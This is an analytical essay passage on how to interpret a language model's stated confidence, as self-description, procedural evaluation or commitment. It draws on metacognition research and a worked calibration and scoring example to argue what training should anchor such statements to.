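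Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, argue that listeners need a reason to accept what they hear, because speakers can mislead them. A speaker can provide one by committing to her message, which means accepting that she will be penalized, directly or through her reputation, if it turns out to be unreliable. Vullioud and colleagues suggest that a more confident message commits its speaker more. On this reading, Anna's "I'm 90% sure" is appropriate if she has good enough grounds to answer for it and will accept the blame if it proves unreliable, and faulty otherwise. Ben may infer that she expects to be right, because being wrong would harm her.

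Tenney, Meikle and Hunsaker propose that overconfidence harms a person's reputation differently when she expresses it in words than when she shows it in her manner. In *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (2018), Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues ask which linguistic cues hearers use to judge how committed a speaker is. These differences matter if a confidence statement is a commitment, but needn't matter in the same way if it is a description. Anna may be equally sure whether she states the time outright or only hints at it, but Ben can more easily hold her to what she stated.

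Anna's sentence could do all three things at once, but we can tell them apart if the train turns out to have left at half past ten. Her description of herself may still have been accurate. Her evaluation may also have been reasonable, since someone who is right 90% of the time at this level of confidence is wrong one time in ten. But Ben, who has missed the train, can still hold her to what she said.

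### A hundred answers at 90%

Now suppose a language model answers 100 questions, says "90%" each time, and gets 70 right. Later, it can either stand by each answer by showing it to a user, or withdraw it. It stands by 95 of them.

A user who takes the 90% as the chance that an answer is correct overestimates that chance by 20 percentage points. If she gains 1 point for relying on a right answer and loses 4 for relying on a wrong one, she would expect to gain 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points per answer. At the actual accuracy of 70%, she loses 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 points per answer. Someone who only has to find another source whenever the model withdraws an answer does much better. He would plan for ten withdrawals per 100 answers and get five.

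Neither of them can tell from the number which answers to worry about, because it is the same for every answer. Suppose the model also gives "50%" to another 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Stood by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 95 |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Across all 200 answers, stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, and answers the model stands by from those it withdraws with an AUROC of 0.81. The difference of 0.26 is as large as the largest gap Kumaran found for phrase ratings in models without reasoning. Relabelling the two groups of answers as "70%" and "60%" would make the numbers perfectly calibrated for correctness, but both AUROCs would stay the same. The new numbers would also be a worse guide to whether the model stands by an answer, because it stands by 95% of the first group and 40% of the second. No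 single number for a group can match both how often its answers are correct and how often the model stands by them.

The table can't show whether the original "90%" is accurate as a description of the model's own estimate. If that estimate was 90%, the model described itself honestly but its estimate was wrong. If it was 70%, the model misdescribed itself.

As an evaluation, the statement fits what the model does next, but it expresses too much readiness. Whether the model should have stood by these answers also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a 70% chance of being right is good enough. If it does four times as much harm, the model needs an 80% chance, so it should have withdrawn all 100 answers.

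A model's confidence statement is a weak commitment. Ben would trust Anna less after 30 confident mistakes, and she would know it, but a model normally doesn't remember its mistakes in the next conversation. Users can stop trusting it, as people did in the game with the overconfident agent Marvin, but this doesn't affect the model unless its developers respond. A listener who treats a model's "90%" like a person's is therefore relying on a penalty that may not exist.

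Real models' confidence reports can be even less informative. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 out of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, so its reports hardly distinguished one answer from another. None of the four models without reasoning got even half the questions on that test right.

On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's activations just after an answer fell into two well-separated groups along one direction. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld. This looks more like a choice between standing by an answer and withdrawing it than like a degree of belief. However, Kumaran had fitted the direction to separate those two outcomes, which makes such a split more likely.

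### Can words carry an implicit evaluation?

Shea and colleagues would object that a confidence statement can't be procedural. They assign representations available for verbal report to system 2, the explicit system, and "I'm 90% sure" is a verbal report. Proust would also normally classify a statement about one's own certainty as conceptual.

Shea and colleagues would count Anna's tip-of-the-tongue feeling as explicit because it is conscious, though, while for Proust it belongs to procedural metacognition. The two accounts also differ on why such feelings are conscious. Frith thinks they have a social function. In an email that Proust quotes on the Brains Blog, he predicts that they arise more often in company than alone, but he isn't sure how to test this. Proust thinks that conscious feelings may instead have evolved because they let an animal compare very different opportunities in a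 common currency, which a solitary animal would also need to do.

Words could carry an implicit evaluation if a signal triggered them the way it triggers a rat's decision to stop waiting. Some evidence from children makes this plausible. Proust describes a study in which experimenters taught three- to five-year-olds which words to use for feelings of uncertainty. The children's statements of confidence then matched their decisions to skip questions. When she and two colleagues left out the teaching, three-year-olds still skipped questions sensibly, and their skill at this was unrelated to how well they understood false beliefs. The teaching may have attached words to a signal that was already guiding the children's choices, but the results don't rule out that it also taught them to think about their own minds.

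Deliberate judgements may also depend on procedural signals. Proust's hunch, reported on the Brains Blog, is that even slow, conceptual evaluation recruits system 1. A historian who doubts a document can give explicit reasons, but her training may also have taught her to feel that something is off, and she may use that feeling to judge when she has checked enough. Her explicit statement "I'm not convinced" would then get its force from an implicit evaluation.

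People can usually remember, compare and reason with whatever they can report. Proust (2007), in *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, treats this free use in inference as a mark of metarepresentation. She also counts the ability to embed one thought in another without limit, as in "Ben doubts that Anna is sure." She finds neither in metacognition as such.

In a language model, a signal may be reportable without being explicit, since developers can train the model to report the signal without training it to use the signal for anything else. The models that Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned may be an example, since learning to state accurate confidence didn't make them better at comparing questions, although they may still have had a common signal underlying both tasks.

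The order of events may differ too. On Shea and colleagues' account, Anna's signal becomes available to her before she can report it. A model that has written "90%" can use the number in any later reasoning, even if the signal behind it could be used only to produce that number. In that case, writing the number would make the evaluation explicit. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model can use its confidence in a new way, such as to rank its answers, before it has stated any confidence.

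If a signal can be reportable without being explicit, the 2014 classification needs only a small change. Metacognition would count as explicit when its signal is available for many purposes, and verbal report would be the usual sign of this in people. The claim about coordination would be affected more. Ben can give a statement the right weight whether or not the signal behind it is explicit, so a useful confidence report wouldn't show that the speaker has explicit metacognition.

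Proust's theory only partly fits language models. Her reply to Carruthers relies on conscious feelings, and nobody has established that language models have them. By that criterion, a model's signals might count as mere automatic adjustment. But on the Brains Blog, she defines metacognition by its function of controlling and adjusting flexibly to the value of information. A model that uses an internal signal to decide whether to answer or run a search could meet that definition.

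The vehicle theory is a further problem. Langland-Hassan points out that if the monitoring is a computation, it could run on something other than neurons, so it is odd to say that the monitor represents properties of neurons. Gemma's ratings also depended on more than how fluently it had produced an answer, and may partly reflect how well the answer fits the question, which is a matter of content. A model's statement can still be read as an evaluation, because that reading only requires the statement to express a signal that guides what the model does, whatever the signal is computed from.

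### Does a confidence statement count as introspection?

If "I'm 90% sure" describes the model's state, it is fair to require both privileged access and a representation of the model's own representations, as Singh and colleagues do.

An evaluation has to meet only part of this standard. Proust says the crucial information for an evaluation comes from the activity it concerns, so Anna gets it by trying to remember the name, and Ben doesn't get it by watching her. This resembles the requirement of privileged access. But the model doesn't have to represent its own representations to make an evaluation, and neither does the monkey.

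A commitment requires neither, since a spokesperson can commit a company to a delivery date without inspecting anyone's mind, and customers can hold the company to that date.

On a procedural reading, a model's confidence statement isn't by itself evidence of introspection, even when it predicts the model's behaviour well. A model that fails tests of introspection may still produce useful confidence statements. Kumaran calls stated confidence a partial self-report of readiness to commit, and warns that a self-report may not track what it appears to be about. Even "self-report" may be too strong a term. Readiness to stand by an answer might produce the words "90% sure" without those words describing it, much as nerves make a speaker's voice shake without her voice describing them. The steering experiments are compatible with either view, since they show that a signal related to stated confidence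 influences behaviour but not that the model represents the signal as its own.

The warning also applies to other questions people ask models about themselves. Perner would say that the effort ratings Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected may only be judgements about the task, even though they look introspective. On Langland-Hassan's account, that needn't make them less useful, because a speaker who judges a question to be hard can conclude that she may not know the answer. A researcher who wants to find a model's errors can therefore use the ratings without first deciding whether the model introspects.

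### What should training anchor the statement to?

How a confidence statement is read also affects what a developer should train for. If the statement is supposed to describe the model's state, the training target is the model's own uncertainty, as in Liu and colleagues' training for faithfulness. Under the other readings, the target also involves outcomes.

Proust lists three things an agent has to learn to evaluate itself well: its general chance of success at a kind of task, how that chance varies from one attempt to the next, and when to act given what it could gain or lose. The model in the example has problems with all three. It gives 90% confidence when its chance of being right is 70%, its ratings barely separate right answers from wrong ones, and it stands by nearly everything it rates at 90%, even when errors would have serious consequences.

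A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and a withdrawn one scores 0. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and stands by 95 of the 100, it scores about 66.5 − 4 × 28.5 = −47.5, assuming the five it withdraws are right as often as the rest. Teaching it only to say "70%" doesn't change the score if it still stands by 95. The models that Wang and colleagues tested behaved similarly, stating doubts and then answering anyway. If the model also learns to withdraw answers below the 80% threshold, it withdraws all 100 and scores 0. To score higher, it has to tell its better answers from its worse ones. A model that withdrew exactly the 30 wrong answers would score 70.

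Kumaran similarly proposes training the internal state that forms after an answer, as well as the words the model later uses, so that the state tracks correctness more closely and the model can still withhold unreliable answers. He suspects that current training may reward signals that regulate a model's style, caution and abstention without tying them closely to correctness, though his experiments didn't test this. His proposal makes sense if one state feeds both the confidence rating and the decision to withhold an answer.

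Merging them completely is risky, however. A model can have good reasons to withhold an answer that is probably right, for example because it would reveal someone's medical history. Such reasons should affect its readiness to answer but not its stated confidence. Keeping Proust's second and third steps separate would avoid this problem. The developer would tie the stated number to correctness, and train the model to decide whether to answer based on that number, the stakes and any other reasons for silence.

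A commitment requires the listener to know that somebody loses something if the claim is false. The Brier penalty penalizes confident errors during training, but the user can't see it, and it doesn't apply to the answer in front of her. A published record of how often the model's "90%" answers are right on the kind of question she is asking would give her some of what she gets from knowing a person's reputation. A company that paid for its model's confident mistakes would come closer to giving her a commitment, although it would be the company's commitment, not the model's.
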